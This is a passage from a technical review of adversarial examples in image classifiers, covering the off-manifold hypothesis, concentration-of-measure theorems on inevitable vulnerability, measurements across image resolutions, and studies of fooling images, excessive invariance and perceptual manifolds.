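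The method's main weakness is the decoder. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold examples weren't very realistic. When a single decoder covered all the classes, some attacks changed the image's true label even with a latent budget of only 0.1, so the predictions counted as errors were correct. The EMNIST results were more reassuring, because 667 on-manifold examples were clearly closer to the neighbour-based subspace than ordinary adversarial examples were.

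### Are on-manifold examples just test errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes on new data that a test set measures. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the quality of the decoder. More data barely affected the success rate of ordinary attacks, which stayed close to 100% against fully connected networks whatever the test error.

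The contrast is good evidence that the two kinds of error have different causes. But calling on-manifold examples generalisation errors is slightly too strong, because a test set samples images at random, while an attack searches for the worst image nearby. A network could classify 99% of test images correctly and still misclassify an on-manifold image close to most of them.

### When the generating process is known

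Kindermans and Staats ran a cleaner version of the experiment. Their Squiggles dataset consists of 60 by 60 pixel drawings of curves, and the classifier decides whether each curve crosses itself. In the version they analysed, 1,200 latent numbers define a curve as a sum of sine waves. A program computes 100 points along the curve and draws them. The drawing depends only on the 200 coordinates of these points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions, while the pixel space has 3,600.

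The program can also compute the correct label for any curve, so an attack that really removes a crossing doesn't count as a success. Stutz and colleagues couldn't check whether an attack had changed the correct label, because they gave each class its own manifold, with no boundary between them. Kindermans and Staats object that real classes meet. In MNIST, for example, some 1s and 7s are indistinguishable.

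A 34-layer network trained on 66 million curves, none repeated, classified 98.75% of test curves correctly. A pixel attack with an l2 budget of 0.15 reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. Spread evenly over the image, that budget is less than one brightness step per pixel.

They then ran projected gradient descent in the latent space, with nine budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most effective budget, 0.075, still left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger budgets reduced accuracy less, because larger changes often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify. Keeping the attacker on the manifold reduced the error rate from 87% to 5%. The latent search may have missed some errors, but it would have had to miss a great many to explain the gap.

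In their second test, Kindermans and Staats extended the manifold instead of restricting the attacker. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel to every training image. Such noise has a typical length of 4.8, which is 32 times the length of the pixel attack, so attacked images now lay well within the region covered by the training data. A network trained on these noisy images had 92.84% accuracy under the same pixel attack. They conclude that the off-manifold hypothesis explains 92% of the successful attacks.

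This second result is weaker evidence than the latent search. Training with noise also makes a network respond less steeply to each pixel, so the linear account of adversarial examples would predict the same improvement without reference to manifolds. The remaining attacks on the noise-trained network also show that a perturbation can look meaningful without lying on the manifold. Unlike attacks on the ordinary network, they concentrated on meaningful parts of the drawing, but most of their power still came from the component that left the original manifold.

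### Obvious mistakes and hard cases

The errors also look different to people. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from the true boundary between the classes by changing its latent numbers until the correct label changed. About 6% of ordinary test curves were within 0.01875 of the boundary, the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the curves that the network got wrong without any attack. On-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to the boundary than typical curves, though not as close as the errors made without an attack. Many look ambiguous to a human, and Kindermans and Staats call such mistakes excusable.

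Pixel attacks worked on almost any curve, however far it was from the boundary. They made the network classify a curve with one big, obvious loop as not crossing itself. So people can't see the perturbation but find the resulting mistake absurd, whereas an on-manifold attack makes a visible change and tends to produce a mistake that a person might also make.

The 94% figure probably doesn't carry over to photographs. The training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and every label was correct. With about 33,000 training curves, the same network reached 89.35% accuracy. If on-manifold errors rise with test error, as Stutz and colleagues found, that smaller training set would have led to many more of them. Photograph classifiers learn from less data with messier labels, so on-manifold errors should make up a larger share of their mistakes.

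When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the drawings, the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks, even though its accuracy rose to 99.59% and the strongest on-manifold attack reduced it only to 98.62%. The larger drawings depend on the same 200 coordinates, so all 10,800 added dimensions are extra codimension. Training with noise helped again, but less than before. At a budget of 0.30, which allows the same change per pixel as 0.15 did on the smaller drawings, accuracy was 88.52%.

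### The case against the off-manifold claim

Serban, Poll and Visser wrote in two surveys, *Adversarial Examples* (2018) and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), that no study had shown adversarial examples to lie off the manifold. They were thinking mainly of detectors, programs that try to flag adversarial inputs on the assumption that these come from a different distribution than the data. The detectors had only limited success, and attackers had found ways around them.

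The failure of detectors is weak evidence either way. A detector can fail because its model of the manifold is poor, even if every adversarial example is off the true manifold. The 2020 survey cites four works for the hypothesis, all of which propose detectors, and its discussion omits the distances that Stutz and colleagues had measured on FONTS. "No evidence" was too strong by then, at least for artificial images, though it was closer to the truth for photographs.

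Both surveys also report that Gilmer and colleagues rejected the off-manifold claim after finding errors on the manifold itself in experiments on concentric spheres. But a sphere in D-dimensional space has D − 1 dimensions, so its codimension is 1 and a point can leave it only by moving inwards or outwards. An attacker there has little to gain from leaving the manifold, whereas an attacker working with CIFAR-10 photographs has thousands of directions that lead off it. The experiments show that on-manifold errors can exist, but they are a poor guide to where attacks on photographs end up. The 2018 survey also warned that the work covered only small cases.

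### Diffusion models as the manifold

Diffusion models generate much more realistic images than the VAE-GANs that Stutz and colleagues used, so they may model the data manifold better. So far, work with diffusion models has only indirectly addressed whether adversarial examples lie on the manifold.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 photographs with the usual budget of 8/255, added random noise to the attacked images and used a diffusion model to remove it. The average l2 distance from the original photographs rose from 1.08 to 3.64. If the attack had moved the images straight off the manifold and the diffusion model had moved them straight back, they should have ended up close to the originals, as they did on FONTS.

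Most of that movement came from the procedure's random noise. When Yuezhang and Wei used the same random numbers for every input, a cloud of slightly perturbed copies of a photograph shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. They conclude that the diffusion model compresses off-manifold perturbations and largely preserves on-manifold ones.

The diffusion model shrinks a random perturbation more when the procedure adds more noise. In a D-dimensional input space, a perfect projection onto a k-dimensional tangent space would shrink a random perturbation to √(k/D) of its length. Under that assumption, the measured shrinkage would correspond to a k of about 940 with 10 steps of noise, 160 with 100 and 120 with 150. These aren't estimates of intrinsic dimension, because the model isn't a perfect projection. But they show that a single diffusion model can represent very different "manifolds", and that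 a perturbation might count as on-manifold at one noise level and off-manifold at another.

An attack on the whole procedure, again with fixed random numbers and 100 steps of noise, reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 23.7%. Every image the classifier received in this test was an output of the diffusion model. The accuracy figures don't establish whether the errors were on the manifold. If all the model's outputs count as on-manifold, then on-manifold errors are common for CIFAR-10, but the errors could be off-manifold if the model leaves some off-manifold perturbation in its outputs.

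*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) gives a reason to distrust diffusion models as a test of whether an adversarial example lies on the data manifold. It uses a diffusion model's score function, which supplies the corrections for removing noise, to separate directions tangent to the manifold from directions normal to it. But it warns that the score function for noise-free images is typically not well trained outside the manifold. Testing adversarial examples would require it to be accurate there.

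Other recent work uses the word "manifold" more loosely. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong, and its plots show these pictures in clusters between the true class and the target class. However, the plots are of internal features of the ResNet-50 under attack, reduced to fewer dimensions for display, so they show how that network arranges the pictures rather than where they lie in the input space. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that ordinary attacks drift off the manifold and tries to pull them back with simple operations, such as resizing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels. These operations don't ensure that an image ends up among the photographs, since an image of random static is still static after resizing.

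For photographs, whether an adversarial example counts as on or off the manifold depends on the model used to approximate the manifold. One could reduce that dependence by splitting each perturbation into its tangent and normal parts under several generative models, then applying the parts separately. If the normal part alone caused misclassification under every generative model, and the tangent part rarely did, there would be much stronger evidence for the off-manifold claim.

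## Must adversarial examples exist in high dimensions?

In the explanations so far, adversarial examples come from how a classifier learns, so a better classifier might avoid them. In 2018, several groups tried to prove that a small change can fool any classifier if the input space has enough dimensions. Their theorems hold, but each one assumes something about how the data are distributed, and photographs don't seem to fit the strongest assumptions.

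### Concentration of measure

The cube [0,1]^D can be cut in half according to whether a point's coordinates average more or less than 0.5. A point's distance from the cut is the absolute value of the sum of all the (xi − 0.5), divided by √D. For a random point with independent, uniform coordinates, each term has a variance of 1/12, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(D/12), and the distance is typically about 0.29 for any D. In 3,072 dimensions, opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart, yet nearly every point is within 1 of the cut.

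The same is true of any other set that fills half the cube, however jagged its edge. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure and describe it with the concentration function α. Let μ(A) be the probability that a random input falls in a set A, and let Aε be all the points within ε of A. Then

α(ε) = the largest possible value of 1 − μ(Aε) among sets with μ(A) ≥ 1/2.

The concentration function α(ε) gives the largest share of inputs that can lie more than ε from a set containing half of them. For the uniform cube and l2 distance, α(ε) is at most exp(−πε²), or about 4% at ε = 1, for any dimension D. On a sphere of radius 1, this share shrinks as D grows. The points within 0.1 of a hemisphere make up 55% of the surface in three dimensions and at least 94% in 500 dimensions, by a bound used in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018).

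To apply this to classifiers, let A be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, or the set to which it gives some other label. Unless A is tiny, almost every input is close to A.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial problem. Half the inputs come from a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half from a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million distinct points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

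It still had errors. Their attack used projected gradient descent but rescaled the point to its original length after every step, so the point stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. The nearest errors it found were on average 0.18 away from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

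Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem that applies to any classifier. For a given error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √D,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest from a typical point is a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions extends to within about 0.10 of the equator, and nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator. Doubling that distance would mean cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. At an error rate of one in 10 million the limit is 0.23, so the network's 0.18 was not far from the best possible.

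The theorem doesn't make errors inevitable, though. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid has 500 coefficients, and the network is perfect if all of them are between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With one million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. A typical input has a little of its length along every axis, so coefficients that are too large and too small average out, but an attacker can move the input towards the axes with the worst coefficients.

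They also checked whether a similar limit could explain a network's errors on MNIST. They cut off 1% of the digits along the direction in which digits vary most, and treated everything beyond the cut as errors. The average l2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors 1.3 away. Its errors were about five times closer than its error rate required, so concentration can't be the main reason for its vulnerability.

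### Any classifier that makes mistakes

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every distribution that concentrates strongly enough, including the uniform distribution on the cube. It uses the error-region definition, so the result does not apply to a perfect classifier.

A lemma by Shafahi and colleagues makes it possible to work out the distances for the cube. If a set fills a share v of the cube, the points within l2 distance ε of it fill at least

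Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π) × ε),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. An error region with 1% of the volume starts at Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. Expanding it by 0.93 brings the sum to zero, which is half the cube, and expanding it by 1.86 brings the sum to 2.33, which is 99%. A classifier that is wrong about 1% of uniform static therefore has an error within 1.86 of 99% of all static images, at any resolution. A distance of 1.86 is only slightly more than the usual budget allows for CIFAR-10, and far less than it allows for ImageNet.

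An attacker may be unable to find an error even when one is nearby. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats whether a nearby error exists and whether an attacker can find it as separate questions. For some distributions, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) constructs attacks that find such errors in polynomial time, as long as the classifier's error rate is not negligible.

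### Images from a smooth generator

Uniform static is a poor model of photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a generator turns k independent, normally distributed numbers into an image. The generator has to be smooth, in the sense that moving the latent numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t. If no label covers more than half of the images, the probability that a random image has a differently labelled image within distance η is at least

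1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, the bound is 0.83. The images are scaled so that their average length is at least √(k − 1), where k is the intrinsic dimension. With L = 1, most images are then within a distance of 2 of an image with another label. If k = 10,000, that distance is about 2% of the average length. But if k = 20, which is close to several estimates for photographs, the average length is 4.4 and the distance is nearly half of it. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the bound, so the theorem is worrying only if images have a high intrinsic dimension.

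Two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many of these perturbations. If they disagree on a fraction δ of images, the guaranteed probability that one perturbation changes both labels is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for a single classifier. This offers an explanation, independent of the models' gradients, for why attacks transfer between them.

All these changes stay on the manifold of generated images. Fawzi and colleagues also show how to defend against changes that leave it. They start with any classifier that keeps its label for all generated images within r of a given one, and build a new classifier that gives each input the original classifier's label for the nearest generated image. Suppose an attacker moves the image by less than r/2. The nearest generated image to the result is also less than r/2 away, so it is within r of the starting image and has the same label. The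 new classifier therefore withstands any change shorter than r/2, on or off the manifold. So with an exact generator and enough computation to find the nearest generated image, leaving the manifold can at most halve the size of the change an attacker needs.

Since the theorem covers any classifier, it also covers people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes can fool human vision too, or no smooth generator with many latent dimensions can describe natural images.

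### Classes with bounded density

Shafahi and colleagues drop the generator and allow even a perfect classifier. They assume only that each class has a probability density on the cube that never exceeds some number U. Consider a label that the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. The inputs with other labels fill at least half, so the inputs farther than ε from all of them have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The class can put at most U times that much probability there. A random member of the class is therefore either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

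1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The printed theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the proof.

If the class is spread uniformly over the whole cube, U is 1. With ε = 1, exp(−π) is 0.043, and dividing by 2π gives 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of inputs are vulnerable. A similar theorem for changes to a limited number of coordinates implies that 99% of inputs are vulnerable to changes in 128 of their 3,072 values.

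The guarantee is necessarily weak for l-infinity budgets. A classifier that depends only on whether the first coordinate is above 0.5 splits the cube evenly, yet an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 8/255 can fool it on only 6% of inputs.

The guarantee is also very sensitive to U. Suppose a CIFAR-10 class used only 90% of the range of each coordinate and was uniform within that box. The box would fill 0.9^3,072 of the cube, so U would be about 10^140, and the bound would stay below zero until ε reached about 10. Real photographs are far more restricted, since neighbouring pixels are similar. If they lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to every pixel thickens the manifold and makes U finite. But U can still be enormous. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises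 the related objection that natural images may all be near the centre of a high-dimensional blob, even though most of the blob's points are near its edge.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the data matter more than the dimension. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. They prove that making the digits b times as wide lets the best possible classifier withstand l2 perturbations b times as long. The images' l2 length also grows by a factor of b, so the classifier's robustness relative to that length stays the same. As with CIFAR-10, ordinarily trained networks became more vulnerable as the images grew. With adversarial training, each doubling of the width roughly doubled the perturbation needed to fool the network, as the theorem predicts. They also compared MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same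 number of dimensions. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much more vulnerable, which they attribute to its images being more varied and U therefore being smaller.

### Small, well-separated classes

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They call a class "concentrated" if nearly all of its probability is in a set whose volume is at most C × exp(−Dε). This is almost the opposite of what concentration of measure requires, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such classes "localised".

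Pal and colleagues prove that if some classifier is robust to l2 changes of size ε, at least one class must be localised. An input is safe only if it is at least ε inside its decision region, and shrinking a high-dimensional region removes most of its volume. For example, a ball in 3,072 dimensions that loses 1% of its radius keeps about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. The constant C is the volume of the decision region, so the condition is weak for a classifier that gives nearly everything the same label. Such a classifier can still be quite robust, for example if it always answers "dog" on data with 95% dogs and 5% cats.

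The proof assumes that no data lie within ε of the edge of the input space, and without this assumption the conclusion can fail. If one class fills the part of the cube where the first coordinate is below 0.4, and the other fills the part where it is above 0.6, a boundary at 0.5 withstands any l2 change shorter than 0.1, although each class fills 40% of the cube. Photographs can also break the assumption, because they contain many fully black and fully white pixels. The conclusion is safer when the attacker has a fixed budget per pixel. The l2 budget then grows as √D, and under the bound by Shafahi and colleagues, too, uniform classes can resist attack only if their volumes shrink exponentially as D grows.

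Pal and colleagues show that small volume is enough for robustness if the classes are also well separated, meaning that each class has little probability within 2ε of the sets that hold the others. A classifier can then assign the whole ε-neighbourhood of each set to its class. The separation is needed because two classes could otherwise occupy the same small set.

In their example on a sphere, the first class lies within 0.1 of a pole, and its members' distances from the pole are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density grows without bound near the pole, so U is infinite and the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the classes, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can move only about a tenth of the first class to the cut and, in high dimensions, almost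 none of the second. Such results prove that a robust classifier exists, but not that training would find it.

### Are photographs localised?

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several attempts to estimate how strongly real datasets concentrate and to derive limits on robustness from those estimates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this work used datasets of small images, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and never tested the same pictures at different resolutions.

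They therefore built three datasets by shrinking large images. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators, and the task is to identify which one made each picture.

To estimate a class's volume, they rotated the axes to match the directions in which its images vary, measured the range of the images along each axis, and multiplied the D ranges together to get the volume of a box. They report λ = −log(volume)/D, so exp(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96, so the box's typical side length shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

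With classes this small, the bound by Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. It rises above zero only when the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds roughly λ/π, which is 0.25 for VegSeed at 32 pixels. This is equivalent to changing every value by half its range, and successful attacks need less than a hundredth of that mean squared change.

The volumes are much less certain. The box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore added about 100 altered copies of each photograph, using flips, rotations, crops and compression, which they describe as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. The narrow sides of the box may mostly reflect how strong those alterations were, and a new photograph could easily fall outside it. Some of the rise in λ is also a statistical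 artefact. Even with 30,000 independent images, estimating 27,648 directions makes the narrowest ones look too narrow, and a standard random-matrix formula puts the effect on λ at about 0.4 at 96 pixels and 0.03 at 32. The bound would still fail at ordinary budgets even if the sides were as long as 0.9. But nobody has measured whether the classes are well separated, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable for real images.

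### Do larger images make attacks easier?

Since the theory doesn't settle the matter for photographs, they attacked real networks. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures on each dataset at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, with no defence, with adversarial training, or with inputs cleaned by JPEG compression or a denoiser. For each network, they looked for the smallest change that would fool it on each correctly classified image, then recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of those images. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. The other two columns are calculated from it.

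| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 to 400 pixels | Root-mean-square change, in brightness steps | Total l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 to 1.7 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as dimension grows. The attacks did need less distortion per pixel, but the total length of the change increased. With a fixed l2 budget of 3, an attacker would reach 90% success on VegSeed at 64 pixels but not at 400. Distortion per pixel is the better guide to what people would notice, because larger images spread the change over more pixels.

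The measured lengths grew by factors of 1.6, 2.6 and 1.3, which fall between two simple predictions. If images were spread uniformly over a cube, the change needed to fool a classifier would have the same length at every resolution. If larger images were like the MNIST digits with copied pixels, fooling the best classifier would take a change 6.25 times as long at 400 pixels as at 64.

The VegSeed figures exaggerate the trend per pixel because they compare the most robust network at each size, which was EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. For ResNet-50 alone, the mean squared change fell from 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 6 rather than 15. The adversarial training may also have favoured small images, because it used up to 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If 0.01 is the l2 length of a step, as is usual, the networks never trained on a change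 longer than 2, which is much smaller per pixel at 400 pixels than at 64. Adversarial training can't explain the whole trend, though, because an undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30 showed an eightfold fall.

The number of inputs to the network can't be the whole explanation either. One of the four architectures uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, and first resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its network has the same number of inputs at every resolution. Without a defence, its mean squared change on VegSeed still fell tenfold. The cause could be the finer detail in the larger photographs or the larger number of pixels the attacker controls. Attacking the same large photographs with changes restricted to coarse blocks of pixels would help distinguish them.

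### Choosing the wrong label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues to targeted attacks. They assume that every label covers at least some share V0 of the cube, however large D gets. An expansion by

√(ln(1/V0) / π)

is then enough to grow the target region to half the cube, after which the untargeted argument applies. If V0 is one in a thousand, the attacker needs an extra l2 length of at most about 1.5. With a fixed budget per pixel, the total length grows as √D, so the extra cost becomes negligible by comparison. The theorem still needs bounded densities, which their own volume estimates contradict, and the assumption about V0 is also untested.

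In their experiments, targeted attacks needed a larger mean squared change than untargeted ones. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the average factor fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.5 at 64 pixels to 2.3 at 128 but was 3.9 at 400, where they suspect numerical fluctuations because the changes are so small. They also report that the absolute gap between the two kinds of attack narrowed on all three datasets. But in l2 length, the gap fell only from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed and grew from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30, so much of the narrowing comes from dividing by a larger number of pixels.

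## How much of the input space does a network assign to each class?

A classifier with K classes divides the whole cube into K decision regions. With ten classes, each label covers a tenth of the cube on average, however the network was trained. Photographs of cats fill only a tiny fraction of the cube, so nearly everything in the region labelled "cat" looks nothing like a cat. This would do little harm if the network assigned low confidence to such inputs, or if they were all far from photographs.

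### Confident labels for static

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) that networks are often very confident about images people can't recognize. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly alters a population of images and keeps the ones that get the highest confidence for some class. They first tested LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST. Within 50 generations, every run produced, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

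AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59%, although the static reached 99% confidence for 45 of them. A second method computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours regular patterns. It raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. These pictures often contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", but people wouldn't have recognised them without being told the label.

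Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the evolved images as an extra class. On MNIST, even after 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still produced new images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

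Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only where to put its boundaries. The area it assigns to a class may be much larger than the area that class's training examples occupy, and it can classify an input deep inside that area with high confidence even if the input is far from the training data. In a linear classifier, for example, confidence rises with distance from the boundary.

### Changes that the network ignores

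A network can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when the true label has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this excessive invariance.

Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, which converts an image's D numbers into D other numbers without losing any information, so it can also run backwards. K of the new numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient search produced the same effect in an ordinary 152-layer network, though the scores matched only approximately.

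They blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, with its position indicating the digit. The networks made no errors on these images. Without the extra pixel, an ordinary network's error rate was 73.80% and the invertible network's was 57.09%. A modified loss, which penalises class information in the ignored numbers, reduced the invertible network's error rate to 34.73%. That is still very high for MNIST, so the usual loss can't be the only problem.

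### The trade-off between the two errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies excessive invariance within a perturbation budget. It describes the attack on a certified MNIST classifier that Balasubramanian and colleagues recount. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within the certified limit of 0.4 per pixel, the classifier agreed with human readers on only 12% of them.

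The general argument starts with ε*, the size of the smallest change that makes an image belong to a different class. Because pixel norms don't match human perception, some changes larger than ε* leave the class the same. A network that is robust only up to ε* may fail on those harmless changes, but one that is robust beyond ε* must give the old label to an image whose class has changed. In one ImageNet example, a change with an l2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible, so no l2 budget handles both correctly.

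For a larger test on MNIST, they automatically altered 100 digits to look more like a similar training image of another digit, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. People gave 21 of them a new label. On those 21, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. The sample is small, but agreement also fell steadily as networks were trained with larger limits. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to this kind of attack than undefended ones.

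Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but it is much less useful for recognizing handwritten 8s in general. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust.

For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. The usual budget of 8/255 is well below that, so the trade-off probably isn't why today's CIFAR-10 networks fail. But the trade-off complicates the idea that class regions are simply too large, because a robust network has to extend each region further around the photographs of that class.

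### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the dimension of the regions where a network is confident. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of points in the cube where the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random static, follow the gradient that raises the class's log-probability, clip the pixels to the range 0 to 1 after each step, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the manifold's dimension with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method (2NN), using up to a million samples per class.

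| Network | D | Participation ratio, confident inputs | Participation ratio, natural images | 2NN, confident inputs | 2NN, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
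| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP scores how well an image matches text, so its perceptual manifold is the set of images whose similarity to a prompt is at least 0.6. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used a prompt of random letters, and the dimensions were the same as for meaningful prompts. All the samples looked like static. However, real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against prompts like "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. The 0.6 threshold therefore excludes typical photographs of cats, so the results describe extreme inputs rather than the images CLIP matches to "cat" in normal use.

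They argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies exponentially many inputs as "cat" that people would not. A set that large would be close to every image, including photographs of dogs. If so, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds that are farther from any given point.

Both predictions held on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rose from zero to over 70%, the participation ratio averaged over classes fell from about 3,060 to about 250. The average squared distance from the starting static to the sample rose from near zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, and the participation ratios for those classes were only 140, 133 and 80.

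The relationship is far from proportional, though. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost the same as a network with no robustness.

### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid. Its centre is a random point in the cube, and they calculate how far another random point is from it. Each coordinate of the two points has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between them has a variance of 1/6 in every direction. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of those directions, which together add (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius R counts. The expected squared distance is therefore about

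(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

In 3,072 dimensions, the first term is 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060, which correspond to distances of 22.6 and 1.4. The usual budget allows an l2 length of up to 1.74, so only the second distance is within it.

But the second term matters too when d is large. In the simulation, the ellipsoid's radii are between 6 and 30, and the expected squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 at full dimension. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change the budget allows. So even in the toy model, high dimension brings the ellipsoid within an attacker's reach only if the ellipsoid is also wide enough.

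### Do the samples measure dimension?

Some objections follow from the definitions alone. A perceptual manifold is the set of inputs that satisfy an inequality, so if it contains any inputs, it has the full dimension D, as a decision region does, whether or not the network is robust. In the ellipsoid model, the first term is therefore zero for every network, and any differences in distance must come from the second term, which depends on size.

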